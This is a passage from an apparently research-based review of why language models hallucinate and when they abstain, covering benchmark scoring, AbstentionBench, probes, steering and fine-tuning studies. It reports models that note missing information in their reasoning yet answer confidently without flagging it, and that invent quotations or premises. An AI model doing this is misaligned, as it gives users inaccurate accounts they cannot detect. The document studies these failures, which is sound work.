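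When children could skip questions, 84% of their answers were right if they chose from five options, compared with 78% if they supplied their own. Adults who could skip also did at least as well with options. Some of the harm that closed questions do in interviews may therefore come from people feeling they have to pick something. But in this experiment the right answer was always among the options, and a yes/no question about a detail the child never saw gives no such help.

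Interviewers can't run a points game with a child witness, because they don't know which answers are right. They can only tell the child that accuracy matters, and Koriat and colleagues left open whether children would be equally selective without explicit rewards. People who test language models usually have an answer key, so they can set the penalty for a wrong answer.

### Why most tests reward models for guessing

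Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models use the scoring in the first row of the payoff table, with no penalty for a wrong answer and no credit for abstaining. Under that scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so a model that admits uncertainty will score lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses whenever it is unsure.

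The paper, three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, first explains why models make things up. A model can learn spelling in pretraining because spelling follows patterns, but a private person's birthday follows none. If the birthday appears only once in the training data, in an obituary say, the model has little basis for telling the true date from the other 364. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which a model fresh from pretraining hallucinates on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors and include some examples of "I don't know".

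Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions. Kalai and colleagues think benchmark scoring discourages developers from doing this, because they use the scores to choose data, methods and models. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points, less than the 5 or 6 for a fair answer containing factual errors.

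OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, illustrates the problem by comparing two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22%. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The table shows how they would compare under different penalties.

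| Points lost for a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini, per 100 questions | o4-mini, per 100 questions | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

A penalty of just 0.05 points per wrong answer would put the more cautious model ahead. But with a penalty of 1 point, even that model does slightly worse than one that never answers. It answered 48% of the questions and was wrong on 54% of those, so it was still guessing too often.

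Machine-learning researchers use "accuracy" to mean the share of all questions answered correctly. Memory researchers such as Koriat and Goldsmith call that share "quantity" and use "accuracy" for the share of given answers that are correct. By their definitions, gpt-5-thinking-mini had lower quantity than o4-mini but much higher accuracy.

### Stating the penalty in the question

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Subtracting points for wrong answers would be one remedy, but if the penalty is hidden from the model, the model has no basis for setting how cautious to be, and developers can reasonably disagree about which model is best.

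Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question. The instructions might say that a wrong answer loses three points, that "I don't know" scores zero, and that the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. Some exams for people, such as India's engineering entrance exam, already work this way, and the SAT once did. A good model would then answer fewer questions when the stated penalty was higher, and developers wouldn't have to choose one level of caution for every use. The researchers want established benchmarks to adopt such rules because they think a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence compared with the main leaderboards.

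*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper published in *Nature*, tests the idea on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. It also repeats the comparison of OpenAI's two models and finds the same pattern, with somewhat different figures. On ordinary accuracy, o4-mini scored 20.6% and GPT-5-mini scored 16.0%. When the instructions said that wrong answers carried no penalty and that the model should make its best guess, GPT-5-mini led by 21.8% to 20.2%, so the older o4-mini's lead had come from guessing more often.

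This amounts to the comparison of free and forced answers that Koriat and Goldsmith made with students. When GPT-5-mini was free to abstain, it answered 37% of the questions and got 43% of those right. When told to guess, it answered nearly all of them, which added about 6 correct answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so the model had some ability to tell which questions it was likely to get wrong.

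The main experiment tested a simple way to reduce hallucination on four leading models of the time. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they don't, it abstains. Under accuracy scoring, this check lowered every model's score because it removed some correct answers. Grok 4's score fell from 0.49 to 0.36. The next table shows average scores per question when a wrong answer loses one point.

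| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Not stated, with check | Stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty and using the check each helped every model. The check helped Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 more than stating the penalty did, perhaps because two conflicting answers provide information about a particular question that a general warning can't. A developer who cares about these scores would have a reason to use the check.

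Kalai and colleagues also report that the check improved scores when the instructions stated that there was no penalty for wrong answers, so a developer would never lose by adopting it. But abstaining can't raise a score under that rule, so they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The small gains of 0.01 to 0.02 came from that choice, so they don't show that the model could abstain without losing correct answers.

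### Objections to relying on a penalty

Stating a penalty helps only respondents who can judge reasonably well whether they know the answer, and the models didn't do this well enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, even though the instructions stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Like the students and children who faced harsh penalties, they generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough.

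Such a failure can have two causes. One is poor discrimination, as with the deceptive questions such as the one about Canberra. The other is poor calibration, which means that stated or felt confidence doesn't match how often answers are right. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it is 90% confident, and 20% of the time when it is 60% confident. With a one-point penalty, it should answer only if it is more than 50% confident, so it will answer in both cases and lose an average of 0.6 points on each answer in the second. A developer could fix this by telling it to answer only when it is at least 75% confident, because its more confident answers are still right more often. No threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones if a model is equally confident in both. The negative scores alone don't show which problem the four models had.

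Partial knowledge may be the hardest case. OpenAI points out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can easily answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. More knowledge won't necessarily make this estimate easier.

The link between benchmarks and hallucination is also less certain than the link between scoring and rank. The *Nature* experiment shows that a different scoring rule would favour a different method, but not that developers would respond by training models differently, or that models would then hallucinate less in ordinary use. OpenAI says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, and it released a model that abstained on half of SimpleQA although this lowered its accuracy score, so the incentive evidently doesn't decide every case. Training rewards act on a model more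 directly than a leaderboard does.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people seldom state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a chatbot something. A model might learn to abstain when it sees a scoring rule and keep guessing when it doesn't. They also acknowledge that three categories (correct, wrong and abstain) are too few. An answer such as "probably 1912, but check" falls between a plain answer and an abstention. Pointing out a false premise tells the user more than saying "I don't know", but a rule with a single score for abstaining treats the two replies alike.

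## Do language models notice that a question cannot be answered, and does permission to abstain help?

To abstain from an unanswerable question when no penalty for wrong answers is stated, a model has to notice that the question cannot be answered, and noticing has to change its reply. Researchers have studied both steps by counting abstentions and by looking for signs of doubt in models' written reasoning and internal activity.

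### How often models abstain

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets, mostly chosen from a shortlist of 82 existing ones, and tested 20 models on it. They sorted the questions into six scenarios, such as false premises and missing context. They made three of the datasets by removing the background from mathematics and science problems, which reduced one word problem to "How many bolts in total does it take?"

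Models can abstain in many ways, so another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each reply is an abstention. Asking for clarification and correcting a false premise both count. The main measure is recall, or the correct abstention rate. On replies that people had also labelled, the judge was right 88% of the time and missed 17% of the real abstentions. It was also given the benchmark's label for whether the question called for abstention, which may have biased its verdicts towards that label. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little.

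Average recall ranged from 43% to 71%. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B did best, and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 69%. Size made little difference. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. Recall varied much more with the type of question. Models were nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknowable answers, but almost never abstained on medical questions from which Kirichenko and colleagues had removed all information about the patient.

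On most datasets, nearly all of the models' abstentions were on questions that called for abstention. This share, called precision, can be high even when a model abstains too often, if the dataset contains few answerable questions. For example, if a dataset has nine unanswerable questions for every answerable one, a model that abstains on 70% of the unanswerable questions and a third of the answerable ones has a precision of 95%.

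AbstentionBench classifies some incomprehensible prompts, such as "doable computer circle forest", as having unclear intent. OLMo 7B, one of the weaker models, described this as a forest-like interface for controlling computer programs in ordinary language. Like the children who were asked bizarre questions, it answered by supplying a meaning of its own.

The models in that survey date from 2024 and early 2025. More recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed the original version to measure both what models can recall and whether they abstain when they don't know. The test covers only one kind of unanswerable question, the kind that has an answer the model doesn't know. A correct answer raises a model's net score, a wrong one lowers it, and abstaining leaves it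 unchanged.

Artificial Analysis lists only some of the figures for each model, but they are enough to estimate the rest for two of the leading models.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Partly answered or not attempted | 37% | 10% |
| Net score (correct minus wrong) | 54 | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but when it didn't give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini. Artificial Analysis calls this percentage the hallucination rate. Gemini's higher net score doesn't prove that it is better at distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't, because nobody made it guess at the questions it skipped, and some of those guesses might have been right.

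The hallucination rate is also a poor guide by itself, since a model that never answered would score a perfect 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, in Artificial Analysis's results for the earlier version of the test.

Models have improved quickly on this test. When it launched in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, but the best model still reached 54. The rise could come from greater knowledge as well as from better abstention. Newer models have since taken the lead on knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in mid-November, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy on this test and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

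### Doubts that the answer leaves out

Reasoning models write out their working before giving a final answer, and the working sometimes mentions a problem that the answer ignores. AbstentionBench normally scores only the final answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues also gave the judge the reasoning, it detected more expressions of uncertainty, including in cases where the model then answered confidently.

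One multiple-choice problem asked how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down when it was 3 metres above the ground, but the researchers had removed the rest of the problem. A model called s1.1 wrote in its reasoning that the ladder's length was missing and that the user might have forgotten to include it. It then tried several lengths, looking for one that would fit the answer options. Its final answer was 6√2 metres per second and did not mention that anything was missing.

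That model produced the right objection, but doubt in the reasoning doesn't always mean that a model has found a flaw. When the judge counted these doubts as abstentions, precision fell, because models also voiced doubts about questions they should have answered. The drop was larger for models like s1.1, whose training encourages them to write "Wait" and criticise their own work.

The test procedure may also have discouraged these models from abstaining. The researchers limited the reasoning to about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then made the model finish. For s1.1, they added "Final Answer:" before its reply. A model can still write "I don't know" after this phrase, but the phrase suggests that a definite answer should follow, much as an adult's question does to a child.

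As Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 tokens to 4,096, the model solved more of the answerable problems. However, its abstention rate stayed level on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and fell on another.

### Stopping a model halfway

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, examined what happens between a model's first doubt that a problem can be answered and its final answer. They used SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math), a collection of altered mathematics problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, the paper with the blackboard problem. The original problems came mainly from American school competitions and a collection of olympiad-level problems. The SUM test set, which was checked by people, has 284 unanswerable problems and 284 answerable ones.

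The models were prompted to use only the information provided, make no extra assumptions, and reply "I don't know" with an explanation if a problem lacked information or had no solution. Even with this permission to abstain, five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters abstained correctly on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems. The range was higher, 31% to 82%, on a set of simpler word problems.

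Liu and colleagues sorted the replies to unanswerable problems into three types. In a correct abstention, the model said "I don't know". In a "hallucinated answer", it invented a missing detail, such as a delivery charge that was not in the problem. In "cognitive fixation", it kept reasoning until it reached its length limit, without giving an answer. The table shows the results for three of the models.

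| Model | Correct abstention | Hallucinated answer | Cognitive fixation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 28% | 55% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 25% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 17% | 36% |

So most of the failures weren't unsupported answers. In one example of fixation, the model had to calculate with an undefined operation. It repeatedly noted that information might be missing, then went on considering what the operation might be. Such a reply would be useless to a user, but it wouldn't mislead them as an invented answer would.

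To find out whether the models had detected the flaw, the researchers interrupted their replies. They stopped replies with fixation wherever the model wrote "wait", and replies that ended with an invented answer at paragraph breaks. At each stop they asked for an immediate answer and, separately, for an explanation of why the question was unanswerable. When stopped, the models could abstain correctly in more than half of the fixation cases and in a smaller but notable share of the others. They could often explain the flaw in both kinds of case.

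This is weaker evidence of noticing than it seems. Asking why a question is unanswerable tells the model that it is, just as asking children to sort silly questions from sensible ones tells them what to look for. Asking directly for an answer avoids this, but a model halfway through a solvable problem could also say "I don't know" because it hasn't finished. That seems to have happened sometimes. When Liu and colleagues told models to consider abstaining as soon as they gave an interim "I don't know", the smallest Llama-based model's accuracy on answerable problems dropped from 62% to 58%.

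The tendency to abstain was also present in the failures, but it was weaker. Replies that ended in correct abstention contained "I don't know" at more of the points where they were interrupted, and the models gave it a higher probability.

### Reading and changing the signals inside

A model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through a series of layers. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something about the text from these numbers. Liu and colleagues trained probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems, using activations from the model's reasoning. The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed, and most were more than 80% accurate by the end, compared with 50% for guessing.

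If a probe classifies 80% of each kind of problem correctly, its d′ is about 1.7. A model that followed the probe would abstain on 80% of the unanswerable problems, far more than any of these models did unaided, but also on 20% of the answerable ones.

A probe only reads information, so it cannot show which parts of a model influence its decision to answer or abstain. To find those parts, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each processing unit in ten models. They tuned the gates to make the models favour answering answerable questions and abstaining on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates towards open, and separately towards closed. The units whose gates resisted the push were the ones that influenced the decision, typically about 5% of the total.

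The units that favoured answering acted mostly in earlier layers, and those that favoured abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Making the answering units ten times stronger nearly eliminated over-abstention, but making the abstaining units even a thousand times stronger barely changed the number of unsupported answers.

Other work suggests that some models decline to answer by default. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), found that signals for familiar names switch off this default. If these signals come on by mistake, the model makes something up. This resembles young children's feeling of competence, because in both cases familiarity is mistaken for knowledge. Both accounts may be right, since the studies used different models and questions, but they point to different causes: a late signal against answering that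 is too weak, or an early familiarity signal that is too strong.

Researchers can also push a whole model towards abstaining. They average its activations over questions that call for abstention, then subtract the average over questions that don't. The difference is called a direction, and steering means adding it to the activations while the model processes a new question.

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) used pairs of almost identical questions to calculate separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. For ambiguity, they compared "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" with the same question without the year, because more than one film has that name. For missing knowledge, they replaced real names with fictional ones.

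Steering worked in the middle layers of the main model, Qwen3-4B, while random directions had no effect. When asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the model normally answered 1940. With the ambiguity direction added, it asked which bill the user meant. However, adding the directions increased abstention on clear, answerable questions too. The three directions overlapped only slightly, with cosine similarities between 0.09 and 0.19 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), but changing one could still alter the behaviour linked to the others.

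Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked for one direction shared by three kinds of unanswerable question: passages that lacked the answer, unsolvable mathematics problems and false premises. Adding this direction to three models raised abstention to between 78% and 100% on questions from those sets that the models had previously answered, and to 88–93% on ordinary trivia, which the researchers hadn't used to find the direction. Weakening the direction also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, so developers can't safely adjust abstention in isolation.

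On the trivia, a steered model's abstention could include a false claim. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the steered Gemma 3 called it a trick question and said that neither man had children. The reply was scored as an abstention, but both men had children with Cleopatra.

In signal detection terms, steering by a fixed amount mainly changes the response criterion. It pushes the model equally towards abstaining on every question, so it doesn't help the model distinguish the questions it should answer from those it shouldn't. A probe provides information about that distinction, but it doesn't affect the reply unless someone builds a system that uses its output.

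### Does a probe show that a model "knows"?

Liu and colleagues conclude from their results that the models knowingly give wrong answers. But a successful probe supports only the narrower claim that the activations contain information an outside classifier can use to predict whether a question is answerable. The classifier needed thousands of labelled examples to learn to do this, and the model may be unable to use the same information when it replies.

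The probe may also have learned something other than answerability, such as any differences in style or length between the altered problems and the originals. Towards the end of the reasoning, it may only be detecting doubts the model has already written down. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this last problem by measuring activations before the model wrote anything. Their classifier also worked on sets of questions it hadn't been trained on, so it can't have depended entirely on the quirks of one dataset.

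Itai and colleagues compared closely matched questions and found that activations in the middle layers clearly separated real names from fictional ones, but not clear questions from ambiguous ones. An unfamiliar name appears in the question itself, whereas an ambiguous question may be unusual only because it omits a year. This result is a reason to doubt that a single, general signal for "unanswerable" is equally available for every kind of flaw.

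Using the probe to change what a model does provides better evidence. Liu and colleagues ran a probe while the model reasoned. When it indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, they inserted a message saying that information might be missing and that the model must not guess, and gave the model a chance to stop early. Correct abstention rose to between 61% and 78% across the five models. Accuracy on answerable problems changed little, with results ranging from a loss of 2.5 percentage points to a gain of 0.7. The models also gave the correct reason more often. For the weakest model, the share of unanswerable problems with a correct explanation rose from 14% to 53%.

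The gain came from both the message and the chance to stop. When the researchers let models stop early without the message, hallucinated answers became more common than with no intervention, rising from 17% to 30% for Qwen3-8B. Stopping a model that is repeating its reasoning doesn't make it abstain, and may lead it to guess sooner.

These results show that the information is useful and that the models can explain many of the flaws when prompted at the right moment. The models may not have recognised the flaws before the message arrived, though, because the message said there were signs of a problem. The ladder problem is a clearer case of noticing, because the model stated what was missing without any hint and answered anyway.

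### Permission, instructions and unmarked guesses

In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a system prompt, which gives a model standing instructions that the user doesn't see. The instructions were to say "I don't know" instead of guessing if the evidence was insufficient, and to ask for clarification if a question was nonsensical, incomplete or based on a wrong assumption. The prompt increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision.

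The prompt gave models permission to abstain and also described several of the flaws that the benchmark tests for, so some of the improvement may have come from telling models what to look for. This made the prompt closer to the grandmother example that helped four-year-olds than to a bare statement that "I don't know" is allowed. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend such a prompt as a practical aid but doubt that it improves models' ability to reason about uncertainty.

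Liu and colleagues' models had explicit permission to abstain but still failed to do so on 46% to 83% of the unanswerable competition problems. The study didn't test the models without permission, so we can't say how much it helped. The later message was much more effective than the opening instruction alone, perhaps because it came when the model was already dealing with the gap in the problem. But it was also more strongly worded, and it appeared only when the probe had detected a likely problem. A fair test of timing would insert the same message at random moments or put it at the start.

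Most people give a chatbot no such instructions. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested what five open models do when someone leaves out the subject of a question. They wrote 142 factual questions, each in a complete and an incomplete version. For example, they paired a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of with "Of which tribe was this chief?" They used a system prompt that requested an accurate and concise answer and didn't mention abstaining. They switched off extended reasoning or set it as low as possible.

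| | Complete question | Incomplete question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 60% | 32% |
| Wrong answer | 39% | 35% |
| Clarification request or other abstention | 2% | 34% |
| Risk (share of attempted answers that were wrong) | 39% | 52% |

The five models abstained on about a third of the incomplete questions, at similar rates. They tried to answer the other 471, but they stated what they had assumed or pointed out that something was missing in only 27 of those replies (5.7%). The researchers counted these by searching for particular phrases, so they may have missed a few. Still, a user would usually have had no sign that the model had chosen a subject for the question.

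Hedging was also a weak sign that an answer was wrong. The models used words such as "might" or "I think" in 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Across both versions, 75% of wrong answers had no hedge. Someone trying to tell a random wrong answer from a random correct one by how tentative they sounded would succeed about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

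Guessing was sometimes reasonable, because some incomplete questions still narrowed the possibilities, and nearly half of the attempted answers were correct. An answer such as "If you mean Geronimo, he was Apache" is useful to the user and makes the guess easy to correct. Scoring only whether a model abstains would treat this answer the same as an unexplained "Apache".

The original labels would have put the abstention rate close to zero. The two people who labelled the replies agreed closely, but both marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. A later check moved 238 replies to incomplete questions into the abstention category, bringing the total to 239.

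### When the question supplies the answers

Children give more unsupported answers to closed questions than to wh- questions, and AbstentionBench contains some hints that models do the same. Kirichenko and colleagues removed the background from three sets of problems in the same way. GSM8K-Abstain contains school mathematics problems with no answer options. The other two sets are multiple-choice, one on mathematics and one on advanced science.

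| Correct abstention on incomplete problems | Llama 3.1 8B | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, no options | 91% | 95% |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 70% | 70% |
| Advanced science, multiple choice | 53% | 78% |

Both models abstained less often when the questions offered options. But the sets also differ in subject and difficulty, and removing the background may leave a more obvious gap in a school word problem, so the comparison can't establish that the options caused the difference. Waterman and colleagues faced a similar problem when they compared closed and open nonsense questions. A better test with models would be to ask the same incomplete question with and without its options.

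In the ladder question, the model treated the options as clues to the missing length and tried to work backwards from them, which is one way options could matter. Another question in the science set had been cut to "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?" followed by four pairs of locations in a cell. The same model chose "ribosome to the proteasome" and wrote a biological explanation. In an exam, it is sensible to assume that one option is right, but that assumption can make an unanswerable question seem answerable.

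A short list of candidates can have the same effect, even without formal options. In one AbstentionBench question, a college counsellor is advising Betty and James, and the model has to say who wants to study science or engineering. OLMo 7B picked Betty and supported its choice with a quotation that wasn't in the text. The younger children in Rohwer's study did something similar when they claimed to know which of the two toys they had seen was in the box.

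Models can still make up answers to open questions. When asked how many bolts "it" takes, s1.1 treated the question as being about the Golden Gate Bridge, referred to an earlier discussion of the bridge that had not happened, and answered one million.

Sadi and colleagues' study also accidentally tested how models respond when answer options are missing. Fourteen of the questions it treated as complete came from multiple-choice exams and referred to options that the models couldn't see, with wording such as "Which of the following". The five models gave 70 replies to these questions. They abstained only 12 times across all the questions treated as complete, so at least 58 of the 70 replies attempted an answer. Some of the questions may have been answerable without the options, but the models rarely asked for them.

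## What does ordinary fine-tuning do to abstention, and can added examples restore it?

Most developers release only a finished model, so outsiders can't tell which stage of training made it more or less likely to abstain. The Allen Institute for AI, however, built its Tülu 3 models on Meta's Llama 3.1 and released a copy from every stage. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter copies on AbstentionBench.

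| After this stage | Correct abstention, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Correct abstention, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Preference training | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

These averages combine changes in opposite directions. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training both increased abstention on most kinds of question, but supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced it on questions with missing context, perhaps because the training data contained few of them. The increases may be partly due to training on similar questions, since Tülu's training data included examples from CoCoNot, one of the collections that AbstentionBench draws on.

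Reinforcement learning reduced the averages by only one or two points. Because another language model judged the replies, such a small drop is weak evidence that reinforcement learning harms abstention. Stronger evidence has to come from other experiments.

Meta's own fine-tuned versions of the same two base models abstained correctly 66% and 64% of the time. With the 8B base model, Meta's version reached 66% and the Allen Institute's 51%. This 15-point gap is much larger than any Kirichenko and colleagues found between sizes of Meta's models.

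### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Answers written for supervised fine-tuning, whether by people or by other models, may contain facts that the model being trained hasn't learned. Researchers have long suspected that imitating such answers teaches a model to make things up.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They had the model answer each factual question 170 times and classified a fact as unknown if it never gave the right answer. For example, when asked "Where is Benedict located?", the model gave answers that included Louisiana and Texas, but never Hubbard County, which was correct. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of questions that were the same size but had different shares of unknown facts.

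The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did little harm because the copies had learned few of them. After fifty passes, the copies had learned them all. The accuracy of a copy trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after fifty passes. Its accuracy on questions that the original model had reliably got right fell from 96% to 56%.

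Across all the runs, a simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the fraction of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same fraction for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy about as much as learning to answer a known one raised it. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on types of question that weren't in the training set. For example, learning where one place is could make the model worse at naming the founder of an unrelated company. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for.

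Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that researchers can choose how a model responds when it doesn't know the answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The unfamiliar questions, which the model was likely to get wrong, all had B or C as the answer. After fine-tuning, the model tended to split its guesses between B and C on other unfamiliar questions, but it still favoured the right letter on familiar ones.

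On trivia questions, Kang and colleagues compared three sets of training labels:

- With the correct answer on every question, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" on the unfamiliar questions, it said "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar.
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels placed regardless of familiarity, it said the phrase equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

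The third model had learned to say "I don't know" but not when to say it, so the examples of abstention added to the training data have to be paired with questions the model can't answer.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) offers a different explanation, that the damage comes mainly from new facts interfering with similar old ones. After a model learned that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, was in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning that "Loc_fcfb42" was in Greece had no such effect, even when the model learned many facts of this kind. If the model were only learning a habit of guessing, both kinds of name should have caused mistakes, because it knew nothing about either beforehand.

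Labelling facts the model doesn't know with "I don't know" should help whichever explanation is right, because the model then neither practises guessing nor learns the new fact. The 2026 paper proposes other remedies, such as keeping the model's outputs close to what they were before fine-tuning. These protect old knowledge but don't teach the model to abstain.

Developers can also remove facts the model doesn't know from the training answers. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took care to match Llama 3's fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this on two newer models, Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. Invented facts fell the most when training answers kept only the claims that the original model could consistently recall. This method also improved abstention on a separate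 test.

### Turning a model's errors into labels

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) trained models to admit ignorance, using labels based on each model's own errors. The model first answered every training question once. The researchers then added "I am sure" after the correct answer in the training data if the model had been right, or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong, and fine-tuned the model on the result. In another version, they replaced the answers to the questions the model had got wrong with an expression of uncertainty.

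One attempt at each question is a crude test of what a model knows. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions will get about a quarter of them right, and this method will label those lucky guesses "I am sure".

On questions with false premises, a 7-billion-parameter model abstained 97% of the time after R-Tuning and 18% after ordinary fine-tuning. None of these questions had an answer, so the result can't show whether R-Tuning also made the model abstain on questions it could answer. The comparison was also uneven, because the R-Tuned model had to label every answer as sure or unsure, while the other model was only told that it could refuse.

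A better test is whether the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. R-Tuning had mixed results on a measure that rewards this. On one set of factual questions about subjects not used in training, it raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score from 64 to 77 out of 100 but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 78 to 75.

Gekhman and colleagues provide clearer evidence that such labels can make abstention selective. They took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". The table compares models trained on the original and relabelled sets, both stopped early.

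| Share of all test questions | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original answers | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Unknown facts labelled "I don't know" | 36% | 22% | 41% |

The second model gave 35 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and 7 fewer right ones. If both models had the same knowledge, the second withheld about 16% of the right answers it could have given and 61% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. The labels also prevented most of the damage from longer training. After fifty passes, 62% of the answers the second model gave were still right, while the first model's share had fallen to 39%.

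### Why the labels go stale

Labels of this kind can also make a model abstain far too often. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which this training cut a model's accuracy on trivia questions from 45% to 29%.

Zhu and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that questions the model represents almost identically can get opposite labels. Suppose a model can correctly say where one minor politician was born but not another. Its internal activations may be very similar for the two questions, yet the first is labeled for an answer and the second for abstention. If the model can't distinguish such questions, it can learn to abstain on the second only by also abstaining on some like the first.

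The second reason is that the labels reflect what the model could answer before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes that. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well, then retested it on multiple-choice questions where it had given the right option a probability below 50%. That probability rose on 69% of them. Many of the increases may have been too small to change the model's answer, but where the answer did become right, an "I don't know" label would train the model to withhold it.

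To solve this, they run this trial training first and discard the unknown questions on which the model improves. They then keep the known questions the model answers with the most certainty and the unknown ones it answers with the least. They report less over-abstention and better overall performance.

Leaving out borderline questions may lower accuracy, though. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, which used ordinary answers, a model trained on facts it sometimes got right reached 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for a model trained only on facts it always got right.

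### Tracing abstention to individual examples

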